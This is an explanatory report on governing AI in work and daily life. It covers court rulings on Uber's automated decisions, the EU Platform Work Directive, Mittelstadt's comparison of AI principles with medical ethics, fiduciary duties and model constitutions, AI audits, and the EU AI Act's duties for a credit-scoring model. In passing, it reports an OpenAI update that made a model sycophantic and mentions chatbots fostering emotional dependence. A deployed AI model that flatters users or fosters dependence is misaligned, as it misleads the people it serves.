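The first case concerned ratings, matching and pricing. Uber had answered the drivers' requests with a PDF containing a general description. According to WageIndicator's summary of the ruling, *April 2023*, the court gave Uber a month to provide the data in a usable electronic form, complete enough for a driver to understand or challenge a decision. WageIndicator also reports that drivers in the Ola case asked about their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", among other things.

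The remaining case involved drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed these decisions. The court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Turner (2023), and treated the decisions as solely automated despite the nominal human oversight.

Uber had to disclose the factors behind a dismissal and their relative weights, according to the drivers' union ADCU (*Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold relevant information (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023). Uber still failed to comply in the case of two drivers. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply.

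The drivers won a right to information and a precedent against token human review. The rulings did not set a fare, limit Uber's share of it or give drivers any influence over the algorithm. If a driver learns that cancelled trips make up 30% of her fraud score, she can show that Uber miscounted them, but she cannot make Uber reduce their weight to 10%. She also cannot tell from her own records whether Uber offered a colleague more for the same trip.

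Drivers can find out more by pooling their records. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* is an extract from the writ in a collective action against Uber over automated pay and trip allocation. Oxera, a consultancy working for the claimant, analysed trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests. In its preliminary estimate, 48% of the drivers in the Dutch data earned less per hour because of the system, losing an average of €7,508 a year. The estimates for the British data are 66.7% and £5,337.

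These are one side's allegations. Drivers who request their data may be unusually dissatisfied, and slightly more than half of those in the Dutch sample did not lose. But the claim shows that data access is useful for more than correcting individual mistakes, since nobody outside Uber could have made such an estimate without it.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU adopted the Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) in October 2024. It applies alongside the AI Act, which classes many systems for managing workers as high-risk. Under the directive:

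- a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account
- people can obtain an explanation of a decision that an automated system made or supported, and can request a review of the more serious ones, to which the platform must reply within two weeks
- platforms may not process data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations, or collect data while they are neither working nor offering to work
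- platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially, and those with more than 250 workers in a country must pay for an expert to assist the representatives.

These rules would have prevented some of what happened at Foodinho and Uber. But a platform that has consulted its workers may still ignore them, as Amsterdam did with the welfare recipients who opposed Smart Check. And the duty to consult covers only employees, while the rules on data protect everyone who works through a platform.

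The directive's rule on employment status may therefore matter more to couriers than its rules on algorithms. Parekh and Bell explain in *EU Platform Work Directive* that the rule requires a "rebuttable presumption" of employment. If the facts suggest that a platform controls someone's work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Employees are generally entitled to the minimum wage and sick pay, which improve their share of the gains regardless of how the software works.

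This route has gaps. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers in the Netherlands as employees (Eurofound, *Uber ruling*, 2026). Some drivers had sided with Uber. In Germany, food-delivery platforms can have subcontractors employ their workers. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports a ban on this practice.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Malta and Cyprus already had laws on employment status in platform work, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. Germany had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*). Unions warn that some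 governments plan to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*).

### Whether a say improves pay, health or job quality

The evidence that consultation over AI makes work better is mostly correlational. The OECD's *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) surveyed 5,334 workers and 2,053 firms in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more positive about AI's effect on their performance and working conditions. Consultation may have helped, but considerate employers may be more likely both to consult workers and to choose good systems.

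The causal evidence on worker representation in general is better but less encouraging. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) studied a German reform that abolished workers' right to a third of supervisory board seats in stock corporations founded after August 1994. Slightly older companies had to keep the seats, which allowed a comparison of similar companies with and without them. The study found no effect on wages or on workers' share of income.

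*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2021) studies a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers representation in companies with at least 150 employees. It compares changes in these companies with changes in smaller ones. Representation had at most small positive effects on wages, health, job security and workers' own view of their jobs. The paper concludes that representation mainly helped workers and employers share information and did little to increase workers' power.

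Neither study was about AI, and a minority of board seats is a weak form of influence. A union that can strike, or a works council that can block a monitoring system, might achieve more. But the results give reason to doubt that the directive's consultation duty would raise couriers' pay by itself. Pay is only part of the case for consultation, because people have an interest in influencing the rules they work under even if their pay stays the same.

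### The platforms' case

Platforms argue that algorithmic management keeps deliveries cheap and lets people work when they like. Suppose an employed courier costs €15 an hour, including holidays and waiting time. At 2.5 deliveries an hour, each delivery would cost €6 instead of €3.20. Customers, restaurants or shareholders would have to pay the difference, and if customers ordered less, there would be less work for couriers. Employing human managers for 36,545 couriers would raise costs further.

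Good evidence supports the argument from flexibility. *The Value of Flexible Work* (Chen, Chevalier and colleagues, 2019) used Uber's records to estimate that American drivers gained more than twice as much from the arrangement as they would have from less flexible work. Uber supplied the data and some of the researchers had worked there, but the finding is consistent with drivers having sided with the company in court. It applies less well to Foodinho's couriers, who had to book shifts in advance and whose choice of shifts depended on their score.

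Paying more per job may not help for long, either. *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate* (2023), by Hall, Horton and Knoepfle, studied Uber fare increases in American cities. Drivers' hourly earnings rose at first but returned to their earlier level within about two months, because drivers spent more of their time without a passenger. Two of the three researchers had worked for Uber, but the mechanism is plausible on any platform that anyone can join.

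A pay rise will last only if someone limits the number of couriers or guarantees pay for waiting time, and a platform that pays for waiting will want to control who logs in and when. Couriers disagree about whether to accept that control in return for guaranteed pay. A student who works two evenings a week may prefer to keep choosing her own hours, while a parent who works 50 hours may prefer the guarantee.

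## Medical ethics: the institutions that make principles work

The law and the medical profession expect doctors to put their patients' interests first, whereas a delivery platform owes its couriers only what the law and their contracts require. Brent Mittelstadt, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, thinks ethical principles have worked in medicine because of duties like the doctor's and the institutions that enforce them. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that AI development has copied the principles without the institutions.

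### The four principles

Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out the four principles of medical ethics in 1979. *PrinciplismQA* (2025), a test of medical ethics for language models, summarises them:

- autonomy: respect a patient's right to make informed decisions, including refusing treatment
- non-maleficence: avoid causing unnecessary harm
- beneficence: act in the patient's best interest
- justice: distribute care fairly and treat patients equally.

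This approach is called principlism. Doctors and ethics committees have to work out what each principle means in a given case and weigh principles that conflict.

By 2019 at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for AI, and many of their lists resembled those of medical ethics. *AI4People*, a synthesis of several such lists, helped to establish this resemblance. The EU expert group's four principles are explicability and close counterparts of autonomy, non-maleficence and justice. The group's draft also included beneficence, the principle that obliges a doctor to do her patient good, but the final list does not.

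### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt's first contrast concerns aims. Doctors disagree about what health is, but they treat a patient for her own sake. The law reinforces this with a fiduciary duty, which obliges someone with power over another person's interests to put those interests first. A patient usually can't tell whether she needs an operation, so her surgeon must not recommend one just to earn the fee. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) explains that such duties protect people who have to rely on someone else's expertise.

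AI companies owe their main fiduciary duty to their shareholders. A firm that sells a loan model, the bank that buys it and the applicants all want different things, so they compete over how to apply a principle. Mittelstadt finds it unacceptable for people to have to depend on a developer's conscience, a company's fear of bad publicity or a public outcry.

Medicine also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, emphasised a paternalistic duty to benefit patients, and later versions gave more weight to patients' own choices. The current code is highly detailed, and those of the two largest computing associations, the IEEE and the ACM, are short and theoretical by comparison. AI developers come from many disciplines, work in large teams and build systems for every part of the economy. Engineers who choose training data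 may never find out that they have hurt someone, whereas surgeons often see this quickly.

Hospitals also have methods for putting principles into practice. Doctors follow policies that already reflect the principles, or decisions in similar cases, and rarely work out a treatment directly from a principle such as justice. They can take hard cases to an ethics committee. In 2019 AI developers could use methods such as value-sensitive design, which brings affected people and their values into the development process. But researchers had tried these methods mostly in universities, and found it hard to tell how far the finished product reflected those values.

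Finally, a patient can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. In most countries a programmer needs no licence, so she can keep working even if the ACM expels her. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the ACM's code had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites a meta-analysis of codes in general, which found that a code reduces unethical behaviour only if an organisation enforces it and makes it part of its culture.

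### From "fairness" to a number

Suppose a bank wants customers to open its app with a selfie, and everyone agrees that the software should be fair. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) cites an audit which found that facial analysis systems had very different error rates for darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Suppose also that the bank has 10,000 customers and can buy one of three products.

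| Product | Wrongly locked out, larger group (9,000) | Wrongly locked out, smaller group (1,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 (1%) | 40 (4%) | 130 |
| B | 450 (5%) | 50 (5%) | 500 |
| C | 45 (0.5%) | 60 (6%) | 105 |

To choose, the bank needs a mid-level norm, which is more specific than the principle but not yet specific enough for engineers to test. If fairness means equal error rates, the bank should buy B. If it means doing the best for whichever group is served worst, the bank should buy A. If it means counting every customer equally, the bank should buy C, which locks out the fewest people.

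People who accept the principle of fairness could sincerely hold any of these norms, so the bank has to give a reason beyond agreement on the principle for choosing one. It might choose A, arguing that the smaller group already has trouble getting banking services.

The engineers then need a technical requirement, such as "no group may have a lockout rate above 4%". Someone has to decide which groups to test, including whether to cover age and disability, and justify a limit of 4% rather than 2%. Someone also has to decide how much fraud to accept, because engineers can reduce lockouts by loosening the software's matching, which also lets in more thieves. A team could meet the 4% limit and leave the smaller group more exposed to theft than before.

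Mittelstadt concludes that each step from principle to norm to requirement needs its own justification. This is also true in medicine, where respect for autonomy leads to the norm of informed consent and then to rules about which risks a doctor has to mention, but neither step is automatic. Principlism offers some help when principles conflict. According to *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024), it sets six conditions for any trade-off, including that no morally better option is available and that the infringement is as small as possible. These conditions rule out careless choices but would not determine whether the bank should write 4% or 2%. Medicine has the advantage that courts, ethics committees and professional bodies have argued over such steps for decades and can settle them, whereas a product manager at the bank may choose the number alone.

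### Whether medicine is a good model

The institutions Mittelstadt describes are not sufficient either, because doctors already had codes, licences and a shared aim when some of them committed abuses. German doctors took part in Nazi experiments, forced sterilisations and killings. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated, began in 1932, 85 years after the American Medical Association adopted its code.

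Mittelstadt accepts that professional standards have not prevented all wrongdoing, but argues that they help people recognise it and that the profession has revised them after its failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi atrocities, and the US National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study. But judges wrote the Nuremberg Code, and Congress passed the National Research Act. This history therefore supports outside law and independent review better than it supports oaths and self-government. That is fairly good news for AI, because a legislature can create a review board much faster than a profession can develop a long tradition.

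Mittelstadt also grants that hospitals must balance their budgets and that private companies develop many treatments. He calls the resemblance to AI companies superficial, because strict regulation stops hospitals from sacrificing patients for profit. If so, regulation accounts for much of the difference, and AI companies under equally strict rules would be in a similar position. He more or less agrees, writing that a principled approach would count as a success if it produced such rules.

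Removing the profit motive is not enough. The Dutch benefits office had no shareholders and was supposed to serve the public, but it ruined families, and the courts upheld its approach for years.

A fiduciary duty also requires a client to serve. It suits a companion chatbot, whose user resembles a patient, but it suits a bank's loan model less well, because the bank has to turn some applicants down and nobody can put both the bank and the applicant first. In such cases, rights and redress have to protect the people affected.

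Some philosophers doubt that the principles are much use even in medicine. *AI Ethics beyond Principles* recounts the objection of Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert, who wrote in 1990 that the principles are "merely names" for matters worth considering. Without a theory that connects them, the principles can't resolve conflicts with each other. If that is right, medicine's institutions might work about as well with a different list of principles.

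### Seger's defence of principles

In a 2022 reply to Mittelstadt, Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI governance, agreed that principles are hard to translate into rules and that companies can use them for ethics-washing. But she thought critics had overlooked that principles also serve to shape a profession's culture. Doctors already know they should "do no harm", and the principle is too vague to tell them how, but medical schools repeat it because it affects how students think about their work.

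Seger argues that principles give people a common vocabulary, which influences the solutions they consider. Developers who think mainly about efficiency will design a diagnostic system differently from those who also think about inclusion. Principles can also create norms that colleagues enforce through social pressure. Doctors once assumed that "doctor knows best", and she thinks the principle of autonomy helped change this.

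Culture matters because no rulebook covers every decision, and people follow rules more willingly when they believe in them. A doctor who doesn't care about autonomy may collect a patient's signature without making sure the patient understands the options. Seger therefore recommends combining binding rules with principles.

This is compatible with most of Mittelstadt's argument, and his evidence partly supports it, since codes did affect behaviour where organisations enforced them and built them into their culture. But medicine is weak evidence for the influence of principles by themselves, because respect for autonomy spread among doctors while research laws, review committees and lawsuits were pushing them in the same direction.

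More recent evidence on AI developers is mixed. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026), a paper on ethics for software engineers, reports that engineers generally know the principles but struggle to apply them. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in OpenAI's publications up to July 2025. Only 16 of 424 articles on its website used any form of the word "ethics", while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. The count suggests that OpenAI's shared vocabulary is one of safety and risk, though public web pages don't show how engineers talk to each other. If Seger is right about vocabulary, staff there will notice a dangerous model more readily than an unfair one.

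Other replies defend the principles as universal. *What do we teach to engineering students* (2024) points out that Beauchamp and Childress drew their principles from common morality, so they apply to engineers as much as to doctors. *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (2025) accepts that the two professions differ but holds that building AI is a kind of human conduct, to which universal principles apply. Both are probably right that developers ought to respect autonomy and avoid harm, but Mittelstadt asked whether developers will actually do so, and someone still has to specify and enforce universal principles.

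One could also apply the norms of the profession in which an AI system is used. *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) criticises research on aligning AI with human morals for mostly ignoring the ethics of particular professions, whose members find general principles too general. A diagnostic tool would then be held to medical ethics and a translation tool to translators' ethics. This is promising for hospitals but offers little to couriers, whose managers never had a comparable professional ethic.

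### Fiduciary duties and model constitutions

Methods and accountability have improved most since 2019. Fiduciary duties for AI companies are still mainly a proposal. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company takes on such duties when it builds an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it over weeks or months. It then owes her four things:

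- loyalty: it may not put its interest in keeping her engaged above her own interests
- care: it has to look for harms that she can't notice herself, such as a slow slide into dependence
- good faith: it may change the assistant only for purposes consistent with the relationship she has invested in
- candour: it has to tell her about important changes.

A company can breach these duties without hurting anyone. A trustee who invests a client's money in her own business has done wrong even if the investment pays off, because she had a conflict of interest when she decided. According to Lange, a company has such a conflict when it trains an assistant to maximise the time people spend with it. The company must remove the conflict, or neutralise it by separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who shape the assistant's behaviour. If it can do neither, it must stop the activity.

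Relying on user ratings is a less clear case. Lange treats them as an imperfect guide to users' interests, so the reliance is at first a failure of care. It becomes disloyal if the company knows about the problem and leaves it unfixed to protect engagement. By that standard, OpenAI's sycophantic update looks more like carelessness than disloyalty, since the company withdrew it within days.

Critics of earlier proposals to make all digital platforms fiduciaries argued that the conflict of interest is built into the platforms' business, that courts could not enforce the duties on such a scale, and that the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange limits his proposal to assistants that people use for long periods, and intends it to supplement regulation. This makes it easier to enforce, but the conflict remains. He admits that current methods struggle to separate engagement from what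 the training rewards. Companies that cannot separate them would have to stop under his rule, and few would accept that voluntarily.

The nearest thing to a new professional code is the document in which an AI company describes how its model should behave. Anthropic calls the one for its model Claude a constitution. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), the philosopher Amanda Askell is its main author. The constitution favours broad values and good judgement over rigid rules, gives an argument for every value or rule, and addresses Claude directly. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec with a public record of changes. *SpecEval* (2025) tests whether models follow such documents, and *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) looks for contradictions within them.

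Mittelstadt suggested eight questions for any statement of AI principles. Behaviour documents do well on some, such as who wrote them and why anyone should follow them. They do worse on what happens if someone fails to follow them, because the company that wrote the document decides the consequences. OpenAI's rules against sycophancy, for example, did not stop it from releasing the 2025 update. Behaviour documents also govern the model's conduct, not that of the people who build it. And they differ between companies, so a user who switches from ChatGPT to Claude gets a model that follows different rules, whereas a doctor's professional duties stay the same from one hospital to another.

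Companies have also become more precise about translating principles into rules. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment that runs to more than 300 lines, with each rule settling a borderline case. This detail helps different reviewers reach the same verdict on a conversation, but it doesn't show that the verdict is right, so the rules still need the separate justification Mittelstadt asked for.

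### Auditors, registers and sanctions

Auditing is the most developed method. Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a company's own staff check a system against its principles before launch, keep a record of each stage and advise abandoning the system if the risks are too great. They took the idea partly from medical devices, whose makers must document under US law that the design suits the intended use. Internal auditors can see everything, but they work for the company they are judging.

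*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outsiders to do this for the most advanced AI companies. It describes four levels of assurance and places the best current practice at the lowest. METR, an AI evaluation group, carried out one of the first audits at that level when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risks. The two highest levels were not yet feasible. At the top level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. In December 2025, most outside evaluators had only an ordinary user's access. They also typically tested a model once, although companies often change their models afterwards.

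Such audits would cover emotional dependence on chatbots but are not designed to cover gradual loss of skills or economic changes. A company could pass one while doctors lost their ability to spot growths without AI and couriers earned less per delivery. The audits also depend on evaluations, and the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very hard to build ones that reliably measure what assessors want to know. AI developers now have methods for turning principles into practice, but these are not yet the "proven" methods that Mittelstadt found missing.

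Legislators have started to give auditors legal backing. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires annual independent audits of major developers of advanced AI, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In September, California passed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the register must exist by 1 January 2029, after which only auditors on it may audit an AI company's compliance with state law. OpenAI supported both bills. A software trade association opposed them because national and international standards were still developing.

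AB 1405 resembles professional discipline. In the version summarised by CalMatters, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it or punish employees who report wrongdoing, and they can be removed from the register for breaking these rules. Failures in financial auditing show why such rules matter. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, as a warning about auditors who depend on a few large clients, and they want to explore alternatives to having the audited company pay.

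Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised the White House that they will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits.

Formal accountability has therefore improved, but it is too early to know whether the new audits will prevent harm. The American measures also discipline auditors, not developers. Mittelstadt suggested that licensing start with the developers of high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police, but none of these measures requires developers to be licensed. An engineer who ignores an auditor's warning therefore has no licence that could be revoked, though she may lose her job. Audits also don't compensate people for harm, so those harmed have to rely on the courts, as the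 families suing OpenAI are doing, or on binding duties such as those in the EU's AI Act.

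## The EU AI Act: turning the requirements into law

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, turns some of the expert group's seven requirements into legal duties for AI systems that can do serious harm. A provider that neglects these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The threat of a fine may push organisations to do what their documents describe, but it can't secure anything the law doesn't require, such as a fair division of gains between a delivery platform and its couriers.

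### The charge of ethics washing

The Act was partly a response to critics who accused companies of ethics washing. Typically, a company publishes a list of principles, and when legislators propose a law, it says the industry is already dealing with the problem. Nobody can enforce the list, so the company gives up nothing by adopting it.

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the expert group, made the same charge against the group's own guidelines. He wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that only four of the 52 members were ethicists. The group had asked him and a colleague to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. By his account, other members objected to the term, and the final text referred only to critical concerns. He also considered "trustworthy AI" a marketing idea, because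 only people can be trustworthy. Even so, he thought the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

Ethics washing is hard to prove in any particular company, since a sincere list and a cynical one can look the same. The charge also fits the EU group less well than it did in 2019, because the Commission proposed a binding law in 2021. Most other regulators have issued guidelines and recommendations instead, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, expected the law to make ethics washing harder, because a company can't opt out of a legal definition of trustworthiness by adopting its own code.

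The AI Act turns some of Metzinger's red lines into law. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation and emotion recognition at work. The newest ban, on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, applies from 2 December 2026. The Act therefore decides whether AI may be used for these purposes, a question the seven requirements leave open. But it does not cover military systems, including lethal autonomous weapons.

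### Which requirements became duties

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. When drafting the law, the European Commission estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. Chatbots and AI companions generally fall into an intermediate class, in which providers must tell users that they are dealing with a machine, a requirement the flattering companion app could easily meet.

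The Act's preamble still mentions the seven requirements, but describes them as non-binding principles (*Recital 27*, artificialintelligenceact.eu). The table compares them with the current law's duties for high-risk systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out that law with this year's changes marked.

| Requirement in 2019 | Main duties for high-risk systems | Weakened or left out |
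|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Articles 14 and 26: people must be able to oversee the system | No specific duty to prevent attachment or dependence, apart from the ban on harmful manipulation |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15: risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: suitable data for training and testing | Privacy, which data protection law already covers |
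| Transparency | Articles 11 to 13: records and instructions; Article 26: telling people about the system; Article 86: explaining decisions | Most of the information goes to authorities and deployers |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10: looking for bias in the data; Article 16: accessibility | Diverse teams and participation by affected people are voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 73: reporting serious incidents, including serious environmental damage | Nearly everything else |
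| Accountability | Articles 17, 43 and 72: quality management, conformity assessment and monitoring after sale; Article 85: complaints | No right to have a decision corrected or to receive compensation |

Well-being lost the most legal force in the Act. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, the authorities are to encourage voluntary codes of conduct on environmental sustainability, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. The expert group had already dropped beneficence from its principles, and the Act made most of what remained of it optional. The Act therefore does not require a bank to study whether its loan refusals are cutting a poor district off from credit, unless the refusals also threaten someone's fundamental rights.

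There is a reasonable argument for this, because a court would struggle to decide whether a company had done enough for society, and a vague duty would invite arbitrary fines. The argument is weaker for the environment, because energy use is easy to measure. The Act requires the Commission to request standards for reducing high-risk systems' energy use, but the Sustainable Digital Infrastructure Alliance (SDIA) calls the list of companies' own obligations "meager".

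### A loan model goes through the Act

A firm that wants to sell its loan model to a bank first has to classify it under the Act. The high-risk class covers safety-related AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. It also covers a list of sensitive uses, known as Annex III, which includes hiring, managing workers, deciding on public benefits and scoring people's creditworthiness. A system on this list can be exempt if it does only a minor task, such as sorting incoming documents, but not if it profiles people. The loan model profiles applicants to score their creditworthiness, so it is high-risk.

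The firm then needs a risk management system that runs for as long as the model is in use. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, it has to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the model against measures and thresholds it set in advance. If the tests show that the model penalises women for career breaks, the firm can retrain it, test it again and tell the bank about any remaining weakness. The risk that is left has to be "judged to be acceptable".

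Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If the bank never reconsiders a refusal, or charges poor customers as much as they will pay, the provider's risk management does not have to address these practices. The same limit would exclude the shortage of eye specialists in Thailand and the repayment rule that ruined Dutch families.

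The firm must next carry out a conformity assessment to check that its loan model meets the requirements before it goes on the market. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes "internal control" for every use on the Annex III list except biometrics, such as facial recognition. Internal control involves no notified body, which is an outside organisation that a government has authorised to check products. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, the firm examines its own quality management, technical documentation and development process. It then signs a declaration, registers the model in an EU database and applies the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys and kettles.

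Self-assessment is practical because providers know their models better than outsiders would, and there may not be enough qualified assessors for every hiring and credit-scoring tool in Europe. But the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that many providers do not know how to assess risks to rights, and signing a declaration does not give them that knowledge. The Commission can require outside checks for more uses if internal control proves ineffective, though it would need evidence of failures that providers may not have noticed.

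### Harmonised standards

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number, because no number would suit both a credit-scoring system and a surgical robot. Technical standards are supposed to fill in such details, and the Commission has asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), more than 1,000 experts are contributing to the committee in charge. National standards bodies comment on each draft and vote on the final text. If the Commission then cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard.

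A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that this shifts the burden of evidence, although the provider must still comply with the law. A firm that hasn't followed a standard has to justify its choice of accuracy tests itself, but if it has followed one, a regulator who thinks the tests are inadequate has to show why. Using the standards is voluntary, but few providers will want to turn down that protection.

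Other certificates do not have this effect. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) assesses a facial emotion recognition system with a detailed catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, but notes that this does not count as a conformity assessment under the Act. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a popular international standard, does not count either, because it concerns how an organisation manages AI and not whether a given system is fit to sell.

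Electrical safety is much easier to standardise than non-discrimination. Engineers can specify how much current may leak from a kettle, because the same current is dangerous everywhere. Discrimination law has no such general threshold, because judges weigh the reasons for unequal treatment case by case.

A standard for the loan model could set a limit, for instance that refusal rates for men and women with the same repayment prospects may differ by at most five percentage points. The model would then pass with an unjustified gap of four points and fail with a justified gap of six. Alternatively, the standard could require the firm to measure the gap and record its reasons. This is more sensible, but it again lets a firm comply only on paper, since a firm with bad reasons would pass as long as it wrote them down. However, the presumption of conformity applies only to the AI Act, so a woman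 who sues under equality law can still win against a bank whose model followed the standard.

The drafting process also favours those who can afford to take part. A large company can pay an engineer to attend committee meetings for years, but a group of welfare claimants usually can't. Until recently, people often had to pay even to read a harmonised standard. In a 2024 case about toy safety, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required free access to the standards in question because they form part of EU law.

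### What the bank must assess

The bank has duties of its own. The European Commission's *Article 27* requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. The bank has to describe:

- how, how often and for how long it will use the model
- which groups of people the model is likely to affect, and how it could harm them
- how staff will oversee it
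- what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

After assessing how a high-risk AI system could affect fundamental rights, the organisation deploying it sends the results to the authority that supervises AI products, using a questionnaire from the EU's AI Office. The organisation may reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, and since this year's amendment it may also include parts of the assessment it made under data protection law.

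The assessment required by Article 27 comes closer than anything else in the Act to covering what happens to people after the model produces its score. A careful bank might notice that applicants in one district have no other lender and decide to give them a second review. But Article 27 does not forbid the bank to proceed if the assessment turns out badly, and it does not require the bank to consult applicants. The preamble only suggests that deployers could involve representatives of affected groups.

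The duty also applies only to public bodies, private providers of public services such as education and housing, and certain banks and insurers (Recital 96). A supermarket that uses AI to sort job applications is exempt, as is a typical delivery platform, although the Platform Work Directive imposes other duties on platforms.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the rule for public bodies is only a minimum, which national authorities may exceed, whereas the duties of providers are the same across the EU. If that is right, a country could require its cities to hold a council vote before using an AI model for welfare, but could not add requirements for the firm that sells it.

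### What the applicant can do

If the bank refuses an applicant, she can ask it for an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* entitles her to a clear account of the role the AI system played and the main elements of the decision, provided the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she considers them harmful to her health, safety or rights. The article is well designed in that it covers both the system and the decision, since the Dutch parents mainly needed to know why they had lost their money, not how the model worked. Still, the benefits office could have argued that its officials had based their decision on the parents' documents and not the model's score, in which case the article would not have applied.

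The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to information about fully automated decisions and a right to contest them. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the AI Act's new right to an explanation to play a smaller role than these older rights, since Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The new right therefore matters most when a loan officer makes her own decision with the model's help. In that case the AI Act gives the applicant a right to an explanation but not to a fresh decision.

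The European consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must enable people to challenge unfair or mistaken decisions. For instance, "the model considered your financial history" would be useless to an applicant, while "we counted two missed payments in March" would let her show that she had paid.

She can also complain to the supervisory authority if she has grounds to think someone has broken the Act, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains. The authority considers complaints when deciding what to investigate. It may eventually fine the provider or take the model off the market, which would help later applicants, but it does not grant her the loan.

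### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Brent Mittelstadt, who doubted that principles alone could make AI ethical, is also sceptical about the law. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argue that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk by assuming that a system deserves people's trust if its risks are acceptable. They trace the confusion to a 2020 white paper in which the Commission blamed a lack of trust for holding back the use of AI in Europe. The Commission intended its 2021 draft law to create that trust. The draft banned systems with unacceptable risks and required high-risk ones to pass a conformity assessment, which would ensure "a high level of trustworthiness".

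But someone has to decide what is acceptable. Suppose 80,000 people who would repay a loan apply to the bank each year, and the model wrongly refuses 4% of them, or 3,200. The provider may find this acceptable because older models refused more. The applicants' view might depend on whether a wrongly refused person could get a second look within a week or would be shut out of every bank for years. Article 9 does not require the provider to ask them. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports that critics' main complaint about the process was that the draft left this judgement to developers and other experts. Laux and colleagues wanted the public to take part.

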